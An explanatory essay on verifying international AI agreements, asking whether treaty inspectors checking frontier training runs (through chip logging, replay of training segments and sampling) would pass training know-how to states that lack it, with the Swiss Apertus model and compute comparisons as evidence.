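# Can states learn to inspect AI training without learning to do it?

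## Why inspecting AI training might teach states to do it

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are following its rules. Governments have long done this for missiles, nuclear material and chemical plants, and researchers now study whether it could support an international agreement limiting the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Such an agreement would need inspectors who understand how companies build those systems. Many governments would want some of the inspectors to be their own people, and someone who learns to check the work may also learn part of how to do it. Nuclear policymakers have had a similar worry for decades. For AI, the worry still rests mostly on argument, because there are no AI treaty inspectors whose careers researchers could follow.

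### What there would be to inspect

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Developers start with random values, then repeatedly feed text and other data through the model, measure how far its predictions miss, and adjust all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. A frontier training run does this at the largest scale of its day, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to produce one of the most capable models. Much of the skill lies in deciding which data to include and in what proportions, how to divide the work among the chips, and what to do when some of them fail or the error suddenly jumps.

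The computing power, or "compute", used in such runs has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade, an increase of about a millionfold, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The brief, which was written by independent scientists and does not speak for the UN, describes compute as the most promising thing to check. Chips are physical, countable and hard to hide in large numbers, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy. Finished models are also poor targets for inspection, because current methods for reading a model's inner workings are not reliable enough to prove anything about it to another party.

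A treaty could cap the compute for any one run, or require a licence or safety tests for runs above some threshold. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one version in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the data centre's owner confirms the notice before releasing the machines. Inspectors would then have to verify that the chips are where their owners say they are, that the declared run is the one that took place (perhaps by replay, or re-running sampled segments), and that nobody is conducting an undeclared run.

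*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, sorts possible AI agreements into five families and rates the feasibility of each. It considers rules on data-centre computations infeasible today but feasible after five years of serious effort on special-purpose verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. The paper makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to split a training run among many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, a few inspectors at a few giant sites will not be enough, and many more countries will host inspections.

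### Where agreements stand in December 2026

No treaty in force gives anyone the right to inspect a training run. The United States and China have a dialogue on AI, but it has already lapsed once. The two governments held a first round in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not outlast the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this to the generalist diplomats who ran it, who lacked technical capacity and authority over frontier models.

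The current dialogue dates from Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the dialogue the "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The next exchange was to occur "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese. On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson was asked whether the dialogue would suffice as a framework for global governance, and replied that China wants the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

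The US and China discussed AI in November but put little in writing. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be a good thing, but when a reporter asked what that meant, he said the two had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, in Czech). The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).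 VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

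As of 4 December, the English-language press seems not to have reported a separate session of the dialogue. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Military contacts have meanwhile grown. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists working groups in November on crisis communication and on unsafe encounters between the two forces. These talks are useful, but opening a data centre to foreigners would be a much bigger step, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Before the September summit, Asia Society expected one to two years of work to produce layered technical channels and modest confidence-building measures rather than a single arms-control treaty.

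### The dilemma

The United States and China both have companies that already train frontier models, so inspecting each other would not teach either country how to enter the field. The risk of teaching states to do so arises when an agreement includes more members, as it probably would have to. Developers can get round controls by renting data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes, so they could evade an agreement between two states unless the countries with data centres to rent joined it.

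A country with no frontier laboratory gives up the option of freely building one later when it joins, and if the agreement fails, it lives with the consequences of whatever the leaders have built. It therefore has good reason to want evidence that the leaders are keeping their side. It cannot rely much on their word, because they have the most to gain from cheating. Satellites can find a large building with a large power supply, but Harack and colleagues judge that a state cannot reliably get detailed knowledge of another state's computations from outside. Somebody has to go in, and the country must either send its own experts or trust whoever goes.

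The argument that this leads to self-defeating inspections rests on three premises:

1. Verification convinces the members of an agreement only if many of them have people competent to carry it out, or at least to judge the results.
2. Competence in inspecting a frontier training run overlaps with competence in conducting one.
3. The agreement exists to limit who conducts such runs.

If all three hold, then the better the members verify their agreement, the more of them become able to do what it restricts.

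The first two claims are empirical. The record of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bears on whether states need competent nationals of their own before they will believe a finding. Most IAEA members accept its conclusions on nuclear material without having taken part in the inspections. The overlap between the skills needed to inspect work and to do it varies widely between professions. A building inspector can see that a beam is too thin without being able to design a bridge, whereas a flight examiner has to be a pilot. The argument depends mostly on where an AI inspector falls between those two, which may vary with the rule being checked. Counting chips takes much less knowledge of training than judging whether the records of a run are genuine.

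The claim about the agreement's purpose is different because the drafters decide whether it is true when they write the text. If a treaty let any state train whatever it liked as long as it ran certain safety tests, spreading the ability to train AI would not breach the treaty, and might even help by giving more states the means to run the tests properly. The dilemma arises only under agreements that restrict training itself.

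The numbered list leaves out another assumption, that skill is what a newcomer lacks. A state with excellent engineers and no chips cannot conduct a frontier training run. US policy towards China relies on this, since it restricts the supply of hardware to Chinese laboratories, whose ability is not in doubt. While a treaty keeps chips under control, a few dozen well-taught inspectors may not matter much. They matter more if algorithms improve quickly, so that the same amount of compute produces more capability, which is another of Harack and colleagues' pessimistic assumptions. They matter most if the treaty collapses, because chip controls could lapse in a week and the inspectors would take their knowledge home.

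### Three harms that look alike

People who object to inspections on grounds of secrecy can have quite different losses in mind.

The dilemma concerns the spread of capability to new states, meaning that a country gains an ability to conduct frontier training runs that it would otherwise have lacked or gained later. The usual term for the size of this effect is uplift, which is how much closer a piece of knowledge brings a state to a capability than it could have come without it. Information is proliferation-sensitive if it would help its recipient build what the agreement restricts.

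A separate harm is the loss of secrets to a rival that can already train frontier models. The rival gains an advantage over the state it inspects, for instance by learning where that state keeps its computing capacity or what its armed forces use it for. The last harm is the loss of trade secrets, which falls on a company. A competitor learns a method that the company spent years and a great deal of money developing. This can happen between firms in allied countries, or in the same country, without affecting anyone's security.

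A single visit can cause any of these without the others. For example, an inspector might be in the control room when a run goes wrong and watch engineers trace the fault and restart from a saved copy. Every frontier laboratory knows how to do this, so the company loses no trade secret and an inspector from the rival power learns nothing new. But an inspector from a country that has never attempted a large run may learn more from this than from the rest of the visit. The example suggests that the inspected party's self-interest is a poor safeguard against the spread of capability, because companies and governments hide what would help their equals but have no reason to protect know-how that all the leaders share.

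*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a 2020 paper by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, gives a well-known theory of how the risk of losing secrets to a rival can prevent arms control. Two rivals would both save money by not arming, but each will hold back only if it can see the other doing the same. A deal therefore needs monitoring, but monitoring that shows whether a state is arming also reveals information its rival could use in a war. In simplified form, let *t* be how transparent the inspected state becomes. Below some level *t*₁, cheating could go undetected. Above some level *t*₂, the inspected state is too exposed to accept the deal. An agreement is possible only if *t*₁ ≤ *t*₂. Coe and Vaynman argue that this condition usually fails between serious rivals, using as cases Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

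This is the transparency-security trade-off, which Harack and colleagues call the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements they examine. It does not cover the spread of capability to newcomers. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the state harmed by transparency also decides how much to allow, and it can refuse. But when inspectors from thirty countries pick up commonplace engineering skill, the host may lose almost nothing, and the harm falls on everyone who wanted few states to have that skill. The number and nationality of the inspectors matter as much as how much each one sees. Two rivals could satisfy the inequality between themselves and still have an agreement through which the other members learn to train AI.

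A different rating by Harack and colleagues is more relevant to that problem, because training foreign inspectors also transfers knowledge. One of their five families of agreements consists of deals in which one state passes AI knowledge to another, and they expect five years of technical effort to improve its prospects only marginally. Such deals are limited by the fear that the recipient will misuse what it learns, and better hardware does little to reduce that fear.

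### How skill passes, and three ways to stop it

How much an inspector learns about training AI depends partly on how much of the knowledge is tacit. Tacit knowledge, a term from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is skill that people gain by doing something or working beside someone who does it, and that is hard to convey in writing. If much of the skill in running a frontier training run is tacit, an inspector would learn little from a week with the paperwork but a lot from a year alongside the engineers.

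How much a state learns from an inspection also depends on what its inspectors already know. In 1990 the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term "absorptive capacity" for the prior knowledge an organisation needs to recognise the value of new knowledge and use it. They were writing about companies, but the idea also applies to governments. A state with no machine-learning specialists would learn nothing from sending officials to even the best laboratory. But those officials would also be useless as inspectors, and if members insist on competent inspectors, they will send the people best able to learn.

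Three remedies recur in proposals for sensitive inspections.

- Managed access lets inspectors into a site under agreed limits on what they may see, measure and take away. The host might cover a screen or bar a room, and then has to offer some other way of answering the inspectors' question.
- A black-box tool is an instrument or piece of software that reports whether a rule is being kept without showing its user the underlying data. A sealed power meter that detects tampering, and from which inspectors could tell roughly how hard a group of chips is working, comes close to this.
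- Under secretariat-only data, the permanent international staff who carry out the inspections see what the inspections collect. Member states receive only conclusions.

Managed access and black-box tools reduce what an inspector can learn. Restricting data to the secretariat limits who benefits from what inspectors learn, but not how much they learn. This works for documents and measurements but less well for tacit knowledge, because staff remember it and may later return to their own governments.

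Black-box tools look like the best way to inspect training without spreading the skill, because in principle their users don't need to know how to train models. They are also the option least certain to exist. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates of what it would take to develop verification hardware fit for use between states, and these ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Members would also have to check that nobody had rigged the tools. The Board's scientists call for multilateral audits of hardware and software to rule out hidden back doors. Those audits would again require experts from many countries, though their expertise would be more in chips and code than in training models.

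## What an inspector learns by checking a declared training run

How much inspecting overlaps with training depends on what the inspectors do. The idea of verifying an AI treaty by replaying parts of a training run goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model of the time. The scheme is detailed enough that we can ask, at each step, what an inspector has to understand and gets to see.

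*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, had already proposed replay as a way to settle who owns a model. A thief has the model's final weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but no record of how training arrived at them. The true owner can produce copies saved during training. A judge can then pick pairs of consecutive copies at random and re-run the training between them to check that the earlier copy leads to the later one. Shavit's problem is harder because the suspect is the developer, who knows the true history of the run. A government that wants to hide a violation may also use more computing power to forge the record than it used for the run.

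### Shavit's scheme, step by step

A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a slice of the weights. Under the scheme, software built into the chip pauses it at random moments, copies its slice to the developer's storage and computes a hash of the slice, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the slice from the hash, but anyone who later receives the slice can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The chip keeps the hash for inspectors. The developer cannot swap in fake weights just before a pause because the pauses are random.

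Inspectors then check a random sample of chips, drawn from a registry of who owns which. For each chip they compare the serial number, read out the hashes and look for signs of tampering. They can do this in the data centre, or the owner can send the chips to a neutral site. Inspectors need to know electronics and hardware security, but they don't need to know anything about training models. They learn how many chips the owner has and, if they go inside the data centre, roughly how the chips are wired together. This stage can also expose the developer's source code, which is more sensitive. The logging software has to find the weights in the chip's memory, and different training programs put them in different places. One solution is to match the memory against the source code, though Shavit accepts that developers may refuse to show it.

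Suppose a forbidden run used a share *q* of the owner's chips, and each of those chips has a probability *w* of holding a snapshot from the run. A sample of *s* chips then misses the run with probability (1 − *qw*)^*s*. With one snapshot every ten days on average, *w* reaches about 95% within a month. Shavit calculates that an owner of 100,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 would face about 771 chip inspections a year if the verifier wanted a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. For a run 13 times as large, the number falls to 60, because a bigger run leaves snapshots on more chips.

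Shavit also roughly estimates how many inspectors the whole world would need. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, the verifier would need about 232,000 samples a year to catch a run of 10^25 operations. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the job would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. These inspectors could check the chips without knowing how to train a model.

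The next step does require such people. For every run, the developer keeps a training transcript of the data in the order it was used, the code, the hyperparameters (settings such as how strongly each batch of data adjusts the weights), and checkpoints (full copies of the weights saved at intervals). At first the developer gives the verifier only hashes of this material, perhaps with basic figures such as how far the weights moved between checkpoints. The verifier uses these to decide which parts of the run to examine.

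An inspector checking a declared training run has to know how a developer could fake a transcript. The developer might claim that a snapshot of a model's weights was the random starting point of a run that had not begun. It might also split one long run into several short ones, each starting where the last ended, so that every piece stays below a treaty's limit. Shavit would require each run to start from weights generated by a known procedure that the verifier can repeat. The developer can also submit a hash of its data and settings before training, when it cannot yet know what weights the chips will record. Shavit suggests that verifiers build up a secret stock of further tests, much as the IAEA keeps some of its methods secret, but whoever invents those tests will have to be good at training models.

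The verifier then picks a segment of training between two neighbouring checkpoints to replay. A computer loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the declared data with the declared settings, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Even an honest replay never matches exactly, because small hardware differences make the results drift apart. The verifier therefore accepts the segment if ‖*W*′ − *W*‖ < ε, where *W* is the declared checkpoint, *W*′ is the replayed one and ε is a tolerance. The tolerance must be large enough for honest developers to pass but small enough to leave dishonest ones little room to cheat, and setting it well takes experience of how training behaves.

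The replay needs the training code, the hyperparameters, the data for that segment and the complete weights. In Shavit's design, these go into a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the verifier learns only whether the segment passed. Building such a cluster is a problem for black-box tools. Even a perfect cluster protects the developer only as long as segments pass. A failure prompts an investigation, and it is hard to see how anyone could explain a mismatch between two sets of weights without looking at the code that produced them. The tolerance for mismatches will never be quite right, so some honest developers will fail the check and have to show their code too.

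Shavit leaves a gap around reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The model generates much of its own training data during the run, so the developer cannot submit a hash of that data in advance. To replay the run, a verifier would also need the reinforcement-learning environments, meaning the tasks and the programs that score the attempts. Developers would be especially reluctant to share these, since they determine what the model learns to do well.

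### How many segments to replay

Take a run with 1,000 segments, and suppose that *F* of them are false, in the sense that the declared data and settings do not lead from one checkpoint to the next. The verifier replays *k* different segments chosen at random. If replaying a false segment always exposes it, the probability of catching at least one is

P = 1 − C(1000 − *F*, *k*) / C(1000, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that happen to contain no false segment.

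If 100 of 1,000 segments are false, the verifier's first random choice misses them with probability 900/1000, the second with probability 899/999, and so on. After 29 choices, the chance of having missed every time falls below 5%. For the same 95% chance of catching at least one false segment, the verifier must replay 258 segments if 10 are false and 950 if only one is. When the sample is a small part of the whole, the simpler formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* gives nearly the same chance of detection, where *p* is the false share and *k* is the number of segments replayed. For 10 false segments in 1,000, it gives 299 replays instead of 258 because it allows the verifier to draw the same segment twice.

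Whether a few false segments matter depends on the rule. Ten false segments hide about 1% of the run, which could be acceptable under a cap on computing power. But if the rule forbids certain training data, such as code for breaking into computers, a cheat might need only 1% of the run.

An inspector learns only a little more from 258 replays than from 29, because every replay uses the same training code and mostly the same hyperparameters. A single segment may even reveal the proportions of the developer's data mixture. Suppose a fifth of the documents in the mixture are computer code, and the segment contains a million documents drawn at random from it. An inspector who counted the code documents would typically estimate code's share of the mixture to within 0.04 percentage points.

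A single segment can miss changes over time. Developers may use different data or settings late in a run, and an observer needs a segment from each stage to see all of them. The formula for the chance of catching a falsification also gives the chance of sampling a given stage. If the stage fills a tenth of the run, a sample of 29 segments has a 95% chance of including at least one from it. So a verifier who can reliably catch a large falsification has probably also seen every large stage, and further replays reveal little more. A treaty therefore cannot protect a developer's methods by allowing only a few replays, and would have to control who or what sees the first one.

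The more segments an inspector replays, the more computing power the check takes. Replaying 258 of 1,000 segments takes about a quarter of the computing power of the original run, and Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

### What later work changed

A few months later, Shavit returned to the problem of how much computing replay takes. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) found a way to test every segment with little computing and replay only the suspicious ones. Their main test relies on a temporary drop in a model's error on data it has just been trained on. They measured how far the model's error on a piece of data lay below its error on data held back from training, and compared this gap in successive checkpoints. In experiments on GPT-2 and the Pythia family of models, the gap usually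 jumped at the checkpoint straight after the segment that contained the data. If a developer declares data that it did not use, the jump should be missing. The tests used as little as 1.3% of the original run's computing power, though the models were small and the researchers do not claim that their methods would catch every forgery.

The tests that need less compute also expose more of the training run. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier is allowed to see the data, code and checkpoints and will keep them safe, and they leave confidentiality to future work. A verifier who tests every segment also samples data from the whole run, and so sees changes in the training recipe that a few replays might miss.

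Shavit's logging depends on security features that many chips already sold lack. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose collecting evidence outside the chips by tapping every cable that joins a data centre to the outside world and recording hashes of the traffic. The verifier can later choose any hash and require the operator to send the underlying data to a separate facility for checking. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 such challenges have a 96% chance of catching at least one, however much traffic there is. The design requires people who understand networks and can make sure that no untapped cable leaves the building. It is meant to make the results of a secret computation very hard to get out, though it does not stop the computation. Cankaya and colleagues leave the replay to others and note that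 exact replay is still difficult.

Replay has become more systematic. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer commits to the complete state of training at regular intervals, and a committee re-runs an interval on its own machines, keeping everything except the hardware the same. Shorter intervals locate a false step more precisely but require the developer to store more evidence. Making replay reliable is harder. After researchers found ways to fool the early protocols, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed scaling them up and making them robust to cheating as unsolved problems.

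Three years on, Shavit's scheme is still a standard part of the discussion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes it in a survey of possible mechanisms, with inspectors analysing logs from sampled chips. But proposals for whole verification systems do not always include the kind of replay Shavit describes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only three include re-running declared work.

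### Three levels of knowledge

What an inspector might learn from all this falls into three levels.

- Some of it consists of facts that help nobody train a model. Chip counts, serial numbers, the location of a data centre and the dates of a run belong here. A rival's armed forces might value them, but a state that learns them is no closer to a model of its own.
- Some of it consists of general skills that universities and public software projects teach openly. An inspector needs to know what a checkpoint is, how developers divide a model among chips, why two honest runs drift apart and how to restart a run from saved files. The broad layout of a training network belongs here too.
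- The rest consists of unpublished methods, which include the exact data mixture, the hyperparameters, the training code, the reinforcement-learning environments and the fine details of a network tuned for one kind of run.

The unpublished methods are the most obvious danger, though it is unclear how much they would help a state that already has the published ones. The weights do not fit any of the levels because they are the finished product. A state that took them would have the model without having learned to train one. Shavit notes that people can copy weights undetectably and run them on ordinary consumer hardware. Leaking the weights from a replay facility would do more damage than teaching its staff a useful training setting.

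Keeping code from inspectors can mean limiting what a data centre can do. Re-running a declared training run to check it gives inspectors access to the code. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard this as a major drawback, since in some futures the code could be as sensitive as the location of a country's nuclear weapons. One of the alternatives they find most promising is to divide a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between them. The pods could still answer users' questions in text, but they could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would check the cables and install cameras, without seeing any code.

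The restriction is crude, however. It could prevent the data centre from handling images and video, and Scher and Thiergart warn that it may stop working if developers change how they train. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has a cruder fallback. If inspectors cannot be sure enough what chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. Inspectors or approved devices then keep checking that the chips stay off, which is a check anyone can learn to do.

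So if an agreement bans large training runs, or shuts down the machines that could perform them, its inspectors mostly need to know only harmless facts. If an agreement permits large runs but regulates what goes into them, people or very good tools must examine the data and code. States that want to keep the benefits of AI will probably prefer the second kind of agreement, but its inspectors would learn more.

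### Does research between rivals carry the same risk?

The closest thing to a published risk assessment concerns research rather than inspection. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four kinds of joint work between countries such as the United States and China: research on verification, shared protocols (agreed procedures and standards), infrastructure such as software or a jointly run computing cluster, and methods for evaluating what models can do. For each, it assesses how likely the work is to push forward the world's most advanced AI, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a back door.

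| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

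These are Bucknall and colleagues' judgements, not experimental findings. They consider verification low-risk because it confirms a claim already made, and the parties can limit the claims to things they all know about. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries photographed each other's territory from the air using only certified sensors of an agreed resolution. They consider protocols even less risky, because writing them mostly means recording what everybody already does. Infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster built for safety research can also train other models. Evaluations can be risky because getting a model to show its full ability may involve techniques that also make it more capable, and because testing for skill with chemical weapons or cyberattacks takes specialist knowledge that states guard.

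Bucknall and colleagues admit exceptions. Some mathematical methods for proving that a system meets a specification could reveal properties that its developer did not know it had. Designing verification hardware may require one side to explain its chips to the other. Inspectors inside a data centre could learn details of the machines and their weaknesses, or of the building's security. A partner could also hide a flaw in a jointly developed tool and later use it to fake compliance. The authors would manage that danger by developing such tools in public and paying people to find faults. There are also exceptions in the other direction, such as general software for running evaluations, which probably exposes little. The authors do not think that rivals should avoid the two riskier areas altogether.

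Part of this reasoning holds for inspectors from many states. If the treaty fixes in advance which claim an inspector may check, and the inspector receives only a yes or no, it matters little whether the inspector's country has a frontier laboratory. Similarly, Open Skies cameras had the same agreed resolution no matter who looked at the pictures.

The assumption that the parties already share the relevant knowledge fails for a newcomer, who can learn from what is routine to the leaders. None of the four risks covers this case. The paper considers whether cooperation advances the frontier or helps a rival, but a state can come much closer to training its own frontier model without either happening. Verification can therefore be rated "minimal" and still spread a lot of capability to newcomers.

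Research also exposes different things from inspection. Two teams can develop a replay method using a model whose code and data are public, and the work exposes real secrets only when someone applies the method to a real run. The exception that Bucknall and colleagues make for inspectors in data centres therefore fits a treaty inspector's work much better than the main rating does.

The order of the four areas changes less than one might expect when they are reassessed with newcomers in mind. Protocols are still fairly safe, though for a different reason. The paper's examples, such as company safety frameworks, standards for reporting incidents and ways to protect weights from theft, contain little about how to train a model. A protocol for keeping a replayable record of a training run would be riskier, because it would have to describe good training practice in some detail. A shared cluster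 looks worse than before, since it would give a newcomer both practice and access to chips. Within verification, counting chips and cables is as safe as anything on the list, but replaying a frontier run is among the riskier activities.

Inspectors can train without replaying frontier runs, however. Choi and colleagues developed their tests on GPT-2 and Pythia, which anyone can download, and a course for inspectors could use similar models. Trainees could practise replaying segments, setting tolerances and catching forgeries without seeing a company's secrets. The course would still raise the general competence of a state with few specialists, as a good university degree would. It could not teach trainees how a run on many thousands of chips goes wrong. They would learn that later, as analysts, by investigating failed replays.

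## Switzerland's Apertus: what a state can train from published methods

Much of the knowledge behind large models is public, so the harm inspections could do by revealing the rest depends on how far a state can get with the public part alone. Switzerland, which has no company that trains frontier models, has tried this. In September 2025 its public institutions released Apertus, a large language model, along with the code, checkpoints and data recipes needed to repeat the work.

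### How Switzerland trained it

EPFL in Lausanne, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano built Apertus. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (also called weights). The institutions trained each on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in 1,811 languages. Training the larger version used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips in the Alps supercomputer and took about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and restarts. A core team of 17 did the work with about 70 other contributors.

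Most of the starting materials were free to download. The team adapted training software from Nvidia, a tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) from the French company Mistral, and large public collections of web text. It added improvements from its own and others' papers. In a trial, a 3-billion-parameter model with all these changes needed 30–40% fewer tokens than a standard design to reach the same training error.

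The team also published what went wrong. A faulty chip driver made performance unpredictable, and a bug in the operating system crashed machines. During the smaller run, the engineers switched to a less precise number format that made training 26% faster, but after another 300 billion tokens the error jumped and they had to undo the change. During the larger run, the error came out as an undefined value, probably because of broken hardware, so they went back to a checkpoint and reran the lost stretch. An inspector might hope to learn about such problems in a control room, but any state can now read about them, although reading doesn't provide practice in handling them.

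Switzerland is a favourable case because few countries without a frontier laboratory have universities as strong or a public supercomputer as large. A state less able to put outside knowledge to use would gain less from the same published methods, and the general skills that inspectors pick up would be worth more to it.

### How good the result was

The team compared Apertus only with models whose weights anyone can download. Some of these are "open-weight", meaning that the developer releases the weights but keeps the training data and often most of the method private. Others are "fully open", like Apertus, and also come with data and code. Before post-training, the later stage that turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored close to open-weight models of similar size on tests of general language understanding. It averaged 67.5%, against 67.3%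 for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size and 69.8% for Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen2.5. It did less well on factual knowledge.

After post-training the gaps were much wider. The scores below, in per cent, come from Hernández-Cano and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Openness | General knowledge (MMLU) | Competition maths (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 70 billion | Full | 69.6 | 30.8 | 30.6 |
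| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | Full | 77.9 | 44.3 | 35.0 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | Full | 61.7 | 51.8 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | Weights | 87.5 | 60.3 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | Weights | 83.7 | 69.2 | 56.5 |

The science questions each have four answer choices, so guessing would score about 25%. Apertus scored barely above that, while the two open-weight models got more than half right. The comparison does not include the closed models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4.

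OLMo 2, a model from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has less than half as many parameters as Apertus but beat it on all three tests, so published methods could do more in 2025 than Apertus shows. Apertus was a little better at general knowledge across many languages, which was one of the project's aims. The Swiss team had not yet applied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is known to help with maths and coding. Most of the other models had been through it.

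Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026 with better reasoning and the ability to handle images and sound. In the announcement by CSCS (2026), Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A state that did want to compete, and spent more, could presumably go further using the same literature.

### The gap in computing power

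Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, every parameter is used in about two arithmetic operations to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Apertus, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A more detailed count by Hernández-Cano and colleagues gives 6.74 × 10^24.

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI models. That is roughly 74 to 80 times as many as Apertus used, depending on the counting method. Epoch separately estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which are similar to those in Alps, and cost $490 million. A run of that size would take all of Alps about two and a half years at the speed Epoch assumes for xAI, and nearly five at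 the speed the Apertus team achieved. Epoch warns that its figures rest largely on vague public statements by xAI.

Grok 4 is also an extreme case. The next table compares Apertus with several other models, using Epoch AI's estimates. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 comes from its list of very large runs. The last column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

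| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Multiple of Apertus | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 3 | 126 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 22 | 143 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 74 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 10 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 0.9 | 148 |

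Epoch labels its compute figures for Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative". If they are roughly right, GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, and frontier models in the summer of 2025 used between 10 and 80 times as much compute as Apertus, depending on which models count as the frontier.

### What leaked methods are worth

We can measure the value of an inspector's knowledge in the same unit. Suppose better training methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of *g* each year. If progress is steady, a state whose methods are *t* months behind the leaders' needs *g*^(*t*/12) times as much compute to match them. An inspector who brought home all the methods the state was missing would reduce the compute it needs by at most that factor.

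Published estimates of *g* range from about 3 to about 60. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count. Some measure how much less compute a newer design needs to predict text equally well, which tends to give low figures. Others compare models that reach the same benchmark scores at different dates, which tends to give higher figures because it also includes gains from better data, better post-training and distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one.

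The best available guide to *t* is how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its index, up from three months in an earlier measurement. The lag varies with the task. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

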